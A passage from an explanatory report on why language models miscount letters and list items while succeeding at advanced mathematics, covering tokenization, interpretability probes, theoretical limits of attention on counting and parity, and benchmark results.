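# Counting, arithmetic and mathematical reasoning in language models: are they separate abilities, and what do failures at one show about the others?

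## What are counting, arithmetic and mathematical reasoning, and how does a language model meet them?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. They now do mathematics at every level from sums to research, but unevenly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. Whether they can had been an open question for roughly 90 years. Eight months earlier, Sato's *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) had shown an OpenAI model getting 127 × 82 wrong and wrongly reporting that the string 11000 has an odd number of 1s.

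Those are two different systems, and the one that found the proof is much stronger, so comparing them proves little alone. But the unevenness also appears within a single model. Sato points out that GPT-5.2, which got 127 × 82 wrong, can write complex fluid simulation code. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses the phrase "jagged intelligence" for models that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, but cannot reliably tell the time.

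Treating a model's slips as evidence against its proofs, or its proofs as a reason to ignore its slips, assumes some view of how counting, arithmetic and reasoning are connected, and that view needs checking.

### The three kinds of task

Counting means reporting how many items of a given kind a text or picture contains. For example, 11000 contains two 1s. Washington State's school standards, in OSPI's *Common Core State Standards for Mathematics* (2022), say that kindergartners should count by saying the number names in order and pairing each object with exactly one name. A person counting therefore has to keep track of both their place among the items and the running number, and can go wrong by skipping an item or counting it twice. Under the California Department of Education's *Mathematics Standards*, children of the same age should be able to count up to 20 things in a line.

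Arithmetic means computing the value of a fully specified numerical expression. To compute 127 × 82, for example, one can add 127 × 80 = 10,160 and 127 × 2 = 254 to get 10,414. Other correct methods give the same answer, because the expression determines it.

Mathematical reasoning means working out which relations hold and what follows from them. It ranges from simple word problems to proofs. If twelve boxes hold eight pencils each and five pencils are missing, you have to see that the number of pencils is 12 × 8 − 5 before you can calculate it. A proof can settle many cases at once. Any odd number has the form 2a + 1, so two odd numbers add up to (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1), which is even. This argument covers infinitely many sums without calculating any of them. Proof-level mathematics is reasoning that produces a proof that experts or a proof-checking program can verify. OpenAI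 used one such program, Lean, for the fluid result.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the field, treats counting, basic arithmetic and word problems separately, and classes word problems as a mixture of arithmetic and reasoning about a described situation. Such mixtures are common. A proof may need a calculation halfway through, and Sato notes that a wrong product at such a step can spoil everything after it. One can count the seats in a theatre by multiplying rows by columns. Even the 11000 example is not pure counting, since the question was whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and one can answer it by switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1 without knowing the total.

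Mathematical reasoning also comes in different kinds, which are hard to separate cleanly. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) considers the idea that language models are especially good at finding counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim. Many of their most famous results up to August 2026 were of that kind, but Gowers shows that the category is hard to define. By Vinogradov's theorem, every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, this means that there is some threshold N beyond which every odd number is such a sum. The proof could therefore count as a counterexample to the claim that no such N exists, though nobody would describe it that way. Gowers offers no precise classification and expected his remarks to become outdated quickly.

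### From text to answer

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, the units the model reads and writes, and replaces each one with a number. A token is often a word or part of a word, but it can stand for other things. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small model to solve the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model's vocabulary had 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop to mark the end. The first sixteen tokens described the starting board and every token after that was a move, so the model chose its next move by predicting the next token. Commercial models also read and write tokens, but their vocabularies are far larger.

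Inside the network each token becomes a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then transforms each position separately. If x stands for the lists that enter a layer, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying networks from the inside, write the layer's work as two additions:

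x′ = x + attention(x)

new x = x′ + feedforward(x′)

(They leave out a rescaling step that real models apply.) After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding program picks one, often the most probable. A forward pass is one run of the input through the network's fixed number of layers to produce one next token.

A language model has a fixed number of rounds of processing for each token, however hard the arithmetic. A model with 40 layers has 40 rounds to find the next token after "2 × 3 =" and the same 40 after "127 × 82 =". A person would spend longer on the harder problem, but the model can do something similar only by producing more tokens.

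A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer and can then read back. Once the model has written "127 × 80 = 10160", that line is part of its input, and later passes can start from it. A reasoning model is one that its developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The working can be very long. In the tests reported in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

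With tool use, the model calls software outside the network, such as a calculator or a program it has written. That software does the calculation and returns the result as text for the model to read. Sato allows that a model with a calculator might have no upper limit on the products it gets right, though it could still fail to call the tool or mishandle the result.

### Looking inside the network

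Right and wrong answers show what a model can do under given conditions, but not much about how it does it. To find out how, researchers examine the numbers inside the network, and this report uses a few of their terms repeatedly.

The residual stream, written x in the two additions above, is the list of numbers at each token position that every layer of the network reads and adds to. Because layers add to it, a researcher can treat its contents at any depth as a sum of contributions and ask which layer made each one.

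A linear probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to read a quantity, such as a count, from those internal numbers. They might run a thousand lists through a model, record the residual stream at some layer, and look for a weighted sum of the recorded numbers that gives the length of each list. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens probes to thermometers because they measure the model without changing it. An accurate probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so Zhang and colleagues rate probing as weak evidence about causes.

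Activation patching is a more direct method, in which the researcher copies an internal state from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. Suppose one run has the input "3 + 4 =" and another has "3 + 5 =". If copying the state at one layer and position from the second run into the first changes the answer from 7 to 8, the answer depends on something in that state. Zhang and colleagues count activation patching among the strongest methods available, but it takes a lot of computation and can introduce artefacts.

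A circuit is a small part of the network that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on one task. To test a candidate circuit, researchers leave its connections alone and overwrite all the others with values from a run on an altered input that has a different answer. If the model still gives its original answer, the circuit is sufficient. The result depends on which inputs the researchers contrast, so a circuit for "addition" is specific to how the experiment posed addition.

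### Three questions that often run together

People who ask whether arithmetic and reasoning are "separate" in language models may be asking whether the tasks differ, whether a model solves them in different ways internally, or whether success at one predicts success at the other.

The tasks differ by definition, so no experiment on a model is needed to show it. Calculating 12 × 8 − 5 is a different task from recognizing that the pencil problem requires that expression, whether a person or a model does it.

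Whether a model uses different internal means is an empirical matter, and the answer need not follow the definitions. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, extracted circuits from five small open models for ten tasks. Some tasks had the same input and different demands. Given "2 * 1 + 3", the model had either to compute the value or to spell the expression out in words. Others had the same demand in a different form, with the sum in digits or in number words. The two computing circuits resembled each other despite the change of vocabulary, while computing and spelling out showed no marked similarity in which connections they used. To see whether one task's circuit could also do another task's work, the researchers calculated

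(score with the borrowed circuit − score on the altered input) ÷ (score of the intact model − score on the altered input)

so that 1 means the borrowed circuit does as well as the whole network and 0 means it contributes nothing. By this measure, too, the arithmetic circuits were of little use for tests of grammar and word meaning, and the reverse.

This is decent evidence that small models handle sums and grammar with largely different circuits, but much weaker evidence about sums and reasoning. None of the ten tasks involved counting or proof, and the models did so badly on the one set of word problems that Kisako and colleagues warn against relying on it. In one model, the circuit for spelling out expressions could also do sums reasonably well, probably because it contained connections that spelling did not need. Kisako and colleagues also caution that two circuits may share very few connections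 and still depend on each other, if the few they share have most of the effect on the output.

A model can be nearly perfect on hard problems and still fail on easy ones, so success at one task may not predict success at a simpler one. With people the prediction is usually safe, and a teacher who sees a pupil get through long division will assume that the pupil can subtract. Bhatia's puzzle model solved 99.9 percent of randomly scrambled boards, none of which it had seen in training. But when given a board one move away from solved, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It had assigned its early mistakes a probability of more than 97 percent. Bhatia had trained the model on random boards, and only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the model had almost never seen the easiest puzzles. A toy model trained on only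 one puzzle cannot explain why GPT-5.2 made a mistake on 127 × 82.

Whether two tasks use the same internal mechanism is also a separate question from whether performance on one predicts performance on the other. Two tasks might run through the same circuit and still have very different success rates because one involves longer numbers. Or they might use separate circuits and improve together because larger models with more training tend to get better at both.

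### Test conditions

Every result in this field depends on what the model was allowed to do before it answered. Sato told GPT-5.2 to "Answer with only the integer" and gave it no tools. OpenAI had about 10,000 copies of its model work together on the fluid problem and let them run code. They produced a proof after 88 hours and roughly 130 billion tokens of output. Any comparison of the two results therefore reflects these conditions at least as much as the difference between multiplication and proof.

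The same thing happened on a smaller scale when Kisako and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer, so the model could not write out any working. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, got 96 percent of three-term sums and 11.4 percent of word problems right. A word problem usually takes several steps, and the model had to do them all in a single forward pass, so the gap alone does not show that the model is poor at working out what to calculate.

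Models can still make mistakes when they have room to work through a problem. In January 2026, Sato also tested the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 through its web interface on a short string of brackets with one extra bracket, and it often classified the string as balanced.

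## Why do language models miscount the letters in a word?

Around the middle of 2024, the question "How many r's are in strawberry?" spread across social media and technology forums as a test of chatbots, according to Cambridge Mathematics. The answer is three, but many models answered two, and some gave the right answer only after a user corrected them.

Dataconomy (2025) reported in December that GPT-5.2 still counted two r's in "strawberry", although Claude, Gemini, Grok and several other chatbots counted three. On 28 April 2026 the official ChatGPT account announced that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the r's, but TechRadar (2026) reported that users promptly found it gave a wrong answer for "cranberry". By July 2026 GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Fable 5 all answered correctly when Opper, an AI company, asked them the original question.

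A right answer to the famous "strawberry" question is weak evidence of counting, because the model may have seen the answer in training. Claude Fable 5 even wrote in its reply that the question had become a well-known test case. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) reports that the leading models of November 2025 passed on "strawberry" but failed on variants of the question and on made-up words. These results are from individual prompts and are not error rates, so they show that those models could still miscount letters, but not how often the best models do so now.

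### Letters inside tokens

The usual explanation is tokenization, the splitting of text into units called tokens. Most current models use byte-pair encoding. As Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) explain in *StochasTok*, this method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common runs of letters become single tokens. In GPT-4o's vocabulary, "book" is number 3092 and "cook" is number 171691, and these numbers don't show that the words differ by one letter.

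GPT-4's tokenizer splits the bare word "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The split changes if a space or a bracket comes before the word, or if the word has capitals. Rabe and colleagues counted 22 different tokens across the variants they tried. A model therefore has to learn the same word's spelling several times.

It can still count the r's without ever receiving the letters one by one. There is one r in str, none in aw and two in berry, and 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, states the general rule. If a text consists of the tokens z₁, z₂, …, zₙ joined end to end, then for any letter a

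count of a in the text = (count of a in z₁) + (count of a in z₂) + … + (count of a in zₙ)

The number of times a letter appears in a word is the sum of its counts in the word's tokens, because each occurrence lies inside exactly one token. The vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store the count of every letter in every token. With 100,000 tokens and 26 letters, the table would hold 2.6 million small numbers.

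So tokenization hides the letters but does not make counting them impossible. The model needs to recall each token's spelling, or at least its letter counts, and to add. Boman's result is theoretical, with no experiments, and a trained model may not have learned to do either. A wrong answer could come from a missing spelling or letter count, or from an addition error. The model could also compute the right total but fail to output it.

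### Learning to spell from text that rarely spells

Why would there be gaps in the table? Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, argue that ordinary text gives a model almost no help with spelling. They put this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells you about another. If X is the text around a word and C is the word's spelling, then

I(X; C) = average of log [ p(x, c) ÷ (p(x) × p(c)) ]

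When the two are unrelated, p(x, c) equals p(x) × p(c), so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Cosma and colleagues contend that the value for real text is close to 0. A word completely determines its spelling, but people who write about strawberries hardly ever mention which letters the word contains, because any reader can see them. Cosma and colleagues compare spelling to common-sense facts, which are also rare in text because everybody already knows them.

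The formula is too strong if taken literally. The surrounding text helps predict the word, and the word determines the spelling, so the text carries information about the spelling for anyone who knows how words are spelled. The argument works better as a claim about what the model observes. It sees "strawberry" as token numbers thousands of times, but only occasionally sees something that links those numbers to letters, such as a typing error or a crossword clue.

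To see how models learn such links, Cosma and colleagues trained small ones, with about 10 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on an artificial language. Its vocabularies ranged from 256 to 32,768 items, and the longer items in each were random strings of four, six or eight characters. Of the 19 tasks, seven involved moving or replacing whole words, and twelve involved characters, such as deleting a given letter or writing a word backwards. The models learned the character tasks late in training and rather suddenly, and even later when the vocabulary was larger. When the researchers added a small module that gave the models information about the characters in each token, they learned these tasks early whatever the size of the vocabulary.

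This is good evidence that tokenization makes spelling slow to learn. It is weaker evidence that tokenization causes miscounting, because none of the 19 tasks involved counting, and commercial models are far larger and train on far more text.

Larger models do learn to spell. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked four open models of about 7 billion parameters to write out single tokens letter by letter. Llama 3 8B spelled 94 percent of them entirely correctly, and the weakest model, Amber, 59 percent. The researchers then trained probes to find where in the network the letters become readable. A token's embedding is the list of numbers that stands for it before the first layer. In three of the four models, a probe could read the first letter from the embedding more than 80 percent of the time, but did worse with each later letter. Probes on the internal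 states became accurate for the later letters only in later layers, after a sharp jump in accuracy that Hiraoka and Inui call the "breakthrough". In Llama 3 8B this jump came a little before the middle of the network.

Hiraoka and Inui took those later readings while the model was spelling, when the earlier letters were already in its context. A model that has to give a count straight away doesn't have those letters in its context. It needs all the letters at once, in a single forward pass, and some of them may become available only after half the layers have run. That would explain how a model can spell a word correctly but miscount its letters, though Hiraoka and Inui did not test counting.

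Studies disagree somewhat on how much the embedding holds. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) probed 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The study placed each word in a sentence with no question about it (The word "cat" appears in this sentence) and read the internal states at that word. In every model, those states held information about the word's first, last and most frequent letters beyond what one could guess from its length or its set of letters. Roughly 70 percent of this extra information was already in the embedding. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the embedding can hold most of this extra information without holding the full spelling. Acharya and colleagues also note that their test words could share a final token with the training words, in which case the probe may partly have learned tokens instead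 of spelling.

### Which words go wrong

If models miscount letters mainly because of how the tokenizer splits a word, their errors should depend on the splits. Uzan and Pinter (2026) tested this in *CharBench*. They drew 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a body of text, asked seven models questions about them, and told the models to reply with only the number. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 89 percent of the time, and the average across the seven models was 77 percent. They then calculated how strongly each property of a word correlated with a correct count. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and a negative correlation means that accuracy falls as the property increases.

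| Property of the word | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| True count of the letter | −0.31 | −0.34 |
| Length of the word | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| Characters per token | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 | 0.01 |

The number of times a letter appears in a word best predicts errors in counting it, and the number of tokens hardly matters. A model that reports too few r's in "strawberry", which has three, fits this pattern. Uzan and Pinter found that models tend to undercount in general.

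Some of the correlation may reflect a bias towards answering "1" rather than difficulty with adding. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model with this bias will score well on such a test without doing much counting, and will do worse as the true count rises. The comparison also doesn't include any words that the models read letter by letter. It can therefore show that one way of splitting a word into tokens is about as bad as another, but not that splitting words into tokens does no harm.

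Tokenization has a clearer effect on questions about a letter's position. The seven models averaged only 44 percent accuracy when asked where a letter first occurs in a word, and 32 percent when asked where it last occurs. For GPT-4o, the length of the token containing the letter was the best predictor of these errors. Boman's sum suggests that position is harder than counting because a model can count a letter with one stored number per token and letter, but to locate it, the model also needs the order of the letters inside the token.

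*SyntaxBench* (2026), the most recent large test of this kind, points more strongly to tokens as a cause. Larni, Nahed and colleagues tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In their counting task, models give the length of a string rather than the number of times a letter occurs, so the scores are not directly comparable with CharBench's. When models answered without a chain of thought, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7 percent for words of one token to 46.2 percent for words of six or more. With a chain of thought, it fell from 100 to 75 percent. One model, Gemma4-31B, gave the length of "undeclared" as 11. The word's tokens are "unde", "cl" and "ared", so the sum the model needed was 4 + 2 + 4 = 10.

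Words of six tokens also tend to be long, and letters are harder to count in long words however the tokenizer splits them. CharBench went no higher than ten characters, which may be why the number of tokens made so little difference there. In another comparison, Larni and colleagues controlled for length by matching each English word with a string of random letters of the same length. The random strings split into smaller tokens, of about 1.9 characters each, compared with 3.2 for English. Across all the tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a clear difference between English and random text, and in 23 of those the random text was easier.

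So unfamiliarity alone does not seem to make a string harder for a model. The failures on "cranberry" and made-up words therefore look less like a problem with rare words and more like a sign that models had learned the answer for "strawberry" without getting much better at counting.

Larger models do much better on length. With four worked examples in the prompt, the three Qwen3.5 models scored 70, 88 and 96 percent at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. But when asked to find the text between two given character positions in a document of several hundred words, the best of the eight models succeeded less than 7 percent of the time. Larni and colleagues did not test any of the largest commercial models, which may do better.

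### A right count inside and a wrong one outside

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) propose in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that models often work out the right count and then override it. They tested open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The next token had to be the answer, so each model had a single forward pass to produce it. The correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score 33 percent, and the models did little better. Most of the Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

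Linear probes did far better than the models. At the last token of the word, a probe could recover the correct count more than 80 percent of the time in most layers, even when the model then answered wrongly. Probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information had been lost by then.

Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what happened next. This method applies the network's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which shows what the answer would have been if the network had ended there. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap in probability between the wrong answer and the right one grew sharply at the end. The attention heads in the last layer added about 9 percentage points to the gap, and the last feed-forward block added another 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the effect came from the last feed-forward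 block.

The logit-lens figures need careful interpretation because they come only from prompts that the model got wrong, where the wrong answer must overtake the right one at some point. Finding where this happens is informative, but it does not show that the model had settled on the right answer before. Activation patching gave weaker support, mainly by identifying a single attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B that made the right answer less likely.

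The probes may also have relied on word length. A letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word, so a probe that detects length can guess the count without any information about letters. Acharya and colleagues balanced their words by count, as Datta and colleagues did, but found that length alone still predicted the answer 44 percent of the time, against 31 percent for always giving the most common answer. Their probes beat such shortcuts in only 2 of the 16 models. They then rebuilt the test so that length, repeated letters and the choice of letter no longer predicted the count, and the probes succeeded in 14 of the 16.

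These models do seem to contain some information about the count, but probably less than the 80 percent figure suggests. In the rebuilt test, the probes were about 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers at every size. That gap may overstate how much information the models have but fail to use, because a probe learns from hundreds of labelled examples and the model had three. These models are also small and score close to chance, so an explanation of their errors may not apply to GPT-4o, let alone its successors.

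### Showing the letters and changing the training

*LLM The Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2024) tested three popular explanations more directly, by removing the supposed cause of each. It used 500 English words and nine models of the time, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

To test whether tokenization was the cause, Xu and Ma put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, or forced the tokenizer to turn each letter into its own token. Counting did not improve noticeably, and in some cases it got worse. Another common explanation was that models lack practice with character-level text. Xu and Ma gave them film reviews and other short texts written out as separate characters, and the models could still tell positive from negative nearly as well as before. The last explanation, based on a theoretical argument, was that letters should be harder to count in words with many different letters. Among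 words of the same length, the number of different letters had no clear effect, though accuracy did drop once words reached about ten letters.

Xu and Ma go too far in rejecting all three explanations, at least for tokenization. A model trained entirely on larger tokens has little experience of words as strings of single letters, and Uzan and Pinter object that added separators make the input longer and unlike anything in training. The experiment does refute the idea that a model would count correctly if it received the letters separately. In Opper's *How many r's in Strawberry?*, a poll of 11 models, Llama 4 Scout also spelled the word out as S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y and then found two r's. Once the letters are separate tokens, the model still has to count repeated items in a list, which models also get wrong.

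The film-review test is weaker still, because recognizing words from their letters does not involve counting anything.

Xu and Ma also tried models with extra training in mathematics or theorem proving, which did no better on the letter tasks than general models. Models trained on code could write a correct Python program to count the letters but often gave a wrong answer when asked directly. Letting the model reason before answering helped most reliably and brought GPT-4o close to 100 percent accuracy.

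Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a particular task, had narrower effects. It raised the score of Xu and Ma's Llama 3 model on counting a given letter from 35 to 70 percent, but lowered its score on counting the different letters in a word from 58 to 35 percent, and on word length from 75 to 64. The model seems more likely to have learned a procedure for one kind of question than the missing spellings, since knowing the spellings should have improved all three scores.

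*StringLLM* (2024) reports broader gains from fine-tuning three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on a range of string tasks. Their accuracy rose by 39 to 57 percentage points, and their scores on general benchmarks barely changed. But the models answered in that test by writing programs, so they may have become better at writing code for strings without becoming better at counting letters themselves.

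Sims and colleagues changed what models learn about tokens by occasionally splitting tokens at random during training, so that "example" might appear whole one time and as "exam" and "ple" another. They then fine-tuned the models, using ordinary tokens, on word games such as picking which of four words has the most n's or which is the longest. A model with 50 million parameters quickly became almost perfect at these games, while one trained without random splitting could not reach high accuracy. The method also worked on a model that had already been trained normally for 30,000 steps, after only 2,000 more steps with random splits. These results are strong evidence that standard tokenization limits small models. However, the games only tested choosing between words, not stating a count.

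Rabe and colleagues added spelling to each token's embedding by averaging the usual embedding with a second one made from the token's first 16 bytes (in English, its first 16 letters) and their positions. They trained two models of about 800 million parameters on the same text in the same order, one with this addition and one without. The ordinary model answered that "strawberry" has two r's, and the modified model answered three. On 2,450 counting questions, the addition raised accuracy from 12.6 to 27.4 percent, so the model still got most of them wrong even with the spelling of every token supplied. Neither model could write a single word backwards.

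## Why do models miscount items they can read one by one?

Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, answers 14 when asked how many times "apple" appears in a row that repeats the word ten times. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, confirmed that each "apple" was a single token, so the model received the same token ten times. Tokens that hide individual letters may contribute to mistakes in counting the letters in "strawberry", but hidden letters cannot explain this error.

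Researchers have studied two possible causes. The network's design produces proportions more readily than totals, and the last layers of a trained model can turn a usable internal count into a wrong answer. For short lists, the evidence points mostly to what models have learned rather than the design.

### Averages instead of totals

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from the attention and feed-forward layers described earlier. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. A head assigns a weight to every position it has access to, and the weights add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average of the information at those positions.

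Suppose a list has n items, k of them are apples, and a head gives every item the same weight, 1/n. If each apple contributes a 1 and everything else a 0, the output is

k × (1/n) = k/n

An attention head that averages over a list with three apples among ten items gets 0.3, which is the proportion of apples, not the count. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) that a transformer without any information about position cannot recover the count from the proportion. Writing a list out twice doubles every count but leaves every average unchanged, so the transformer cannot tell "pear apple" from "pear apple pear apple".

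Real models also have information about position, which can supply n, and a feed-forward block could then compute k. But one more apple changes the average by only 1/n, which is 0.1 for ten items and 0.001 for 1,000. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so a single number in that format cannot distinguish 700 apples among 1,000 items from 701. This is a practical difficulty rather than an absolute limit, because a network can spread a quantity over many numbers.

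A head could also attend only to the apples. Each of the k apples then gets a weight of 1/k, and the network can invert that weight to recover k. The differences between the weights for successive counts now shrink even faster: 1/10 and 1/11 differ by 0.009, but 1/100 and 1/101 differ by only 0.0001. Yehudai and colleagues proved that a standard feed-forward block needs a width that grows in proportion to n to invert such fractions accurately enough for counts up to n. A trained model's width is fixed, so this method must fail beyond some length.

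Another method keeps a separate slot for every kind of token. If the only tokens are a, b and c, the network can represent them as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average over "a a b a c" is then (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the proportion of each token. This works if the list of numbers at each position is at least as long as the vocabulary. In commercial models, the vocabulary often exceeds 100,000 tokens and the list has only thousands of numbers, so the representations overlap and one token's count distorts another's. When the vocabulary is at least twice as long as the list, some inputs produce an error that grows at least as fast as √n. Small transformers that Yehudai and colleagues trained from scratch got steadily worse at counting as the vocabulary outgrew the list.

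### What the counting theorems assume

Those limits apply to particular methods, and a trained model might use a different one. Yehudai and colleagues therefore also proved two more general results. One concerns the count of the most frequent item in a list. A one-layer transformer can do this only if

(numbers per position) × (attention heads) × (bits of precision)

grows at least in proportion to the vocabulary or the list, whichever is smaller. All information about the list reaches the last position through attention, so a bigger feed-forward block doesn't help. The proof does not extend to networks with more layers.

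The other result covers any number of layers but assumes a limit on how much the network can magnify small differences in its input. If m is the vocabulary size, d the length of the list of numbers at each position, R the largest size of a token's representation and A the network's maximum magnification, then for some input with N copies of one token,

error ≥ N/2 − (A × R) ÷ (m^(1/d) − 1)

When many tokens share a limited space, two of them, x and y, must lie close together. A network counting x's should give a large number after N copies of x and a number close to zero after N copies of y, so it has to magnify the small difference between x and y.

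This theorem gives a reason to expect errors in very long inputs, but it has little bearing on short lists, such as one with 11 items. With m = 100,000, d = 4,096 and A × R as low as 1, the subtracted term is about 355, so the formula does not guarantee any error until N passes about 710. A large network can usually magnify differences far more than this assumes, which raises the threshold further.

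Yehudai and colleagues also tested four trained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, which had to answer immediately. All four made larger errors on longer lists, but Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, which were trained heavily on code, mathematics or synthetic logic problems, did much better than Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. Yehudai and colleagues attribute the remaining rise in error to the architecture. That may be part of the cause, but all four models are transformers, so the large gap between them suggests that training matters at least as much at these lengths.

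### Odd or even

Theorists have paid most attention to parity, a simpler-looking task that asks whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of 1s. GPT-5.2's mistake on 11000 was a parity error. Parity is hard for a network that averages because changing any one symbol flips the right answer.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved a strict limit for "hard" attention, where each head looks only at the position with the highest score. He showed that fixing a small share of the symbols can control where the heads look, so that the output depends on almost none of the other symbols. Real models use soft attention, the weighted average described above. For these models, Hahn proved the weaker result that changing one symbol shifts the final internal state by at most a constant divided by the string's length, n. The network's probabilities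 for "odd" and "even" therefore approach fifty-fifty on long strings. The proof assumes that the network's operations are smooth, so that a tiny change in input cannot cause a jump in output.

A network can give the right answer every time while assigning it a probability barely above 50 percent. Chiang and Cholak (*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, 2022) built a two-layer transformer by hand that computes parity, or whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even, for strings of any length. The first layer computes k/n, where k is the number of 1s and n is the input length, and uses it to mark position k. The second layer checks whether that position is odd or even. The network made no mistakes on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. But its final signal is at most 2/n² for even n, so the right answer gets a probability of about 50.5 percent at n = 10 and 50.00005 percent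 at n = 1,000. They also showed that layer normalization, a rescaling step used in real models, can bring the probability arbitrarily close to 100 percent if it omits a small constant that real software adds for stability.

The hand-built network also needs to know the string's length in advance. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, removed this requirement and other unrealistic assumptions with a four-layer design, and proved that one layer is never enough. They counted how many single-symbol changes would flip the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity that number is n, but for a one-layer transformer it grows only about as fast as √n, apart from logarithmic factors. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, adds that one layer is ruled out only if the feed-forward block stays the same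 size as the strings get longer.

Large commercial models have dozens of layers, more than enough to compute parity in principle, but training may not find such a solution. The transformers that Chiang and Cholak trained on parity did not learn it. Hahn and Rofin (2024) offer an explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* They proved that if a transformer's output depends on every symbol, tiny changes to its parameters will greatly alter its answers on long strings. Training proceeds by small adjustments, so it is unlikely to settle on such a fragile solution. The fragility disappears if the model can write down intermediate results.

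None of these results explains the mistake on 11000, because they concern strings that can grow without limit. There are only 32 strings of five binary digits, few enough for a network to memorize.

### Learning to count past the examples

A child who can count 50 apples can usually count 51. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) tested whether the same is true of small transformers. They trained networks with one, two or four layers on rows of up to 50 identical items, then tested them on rows of 51 to 100.

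The models learned to recite the numbers up to 100 perfectly but still got none of the larger counts right. They did much better after seeing up to 100 of some other item, like someone who has counted 100 bananas but never more than 50 apples. In a harder version, the model had to count on from a given starting number, such as 45, so training covered every number up to 100 without ever showing more than 50 items. Only a four-layer network with rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order, came close to perfect, scoring 98.9 percent in the best of five runs. Even that network failed on rows four times as long as those in training.

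Older recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and update a running state, passed this test with a single layer. Transformers process all the items in parallel and keep no such state within a forward pass. Chang and Bisk avoid the theorems' stronger assumptions, such as hard attention and infinite length, and their experiment is good evidence that transformers don't easily learn the rule "one more item, next number". But their networks were tiny and learned only to count, so the experiment doesn't show how far a large model can count after seeing many examples at each size.

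### Eleven words in a list

The most detailed test of short lists is *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026). It tested seven open models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, on the same 1,300 prompts. Each prompt contained a list of 3 to 15 items in brackets and asked for the number of items as a single integer. The items were common English words, rare English words, nouns from one foreign language, nouns from several, or random strings such as "7nyh5". Each combination of length and type had 20 lists.

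The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the longer lists.

| Model and type of item | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, common words | 100 | 5 | 75 | 25 | 85 | 0 |
| Qwen 32B, random strings | 100 | 55 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| Qwen 72B, common words | 80 | 95 | 60 | 85 | 60 | 65 |
| Gemma 27B, common words | 75 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 70B, common words | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

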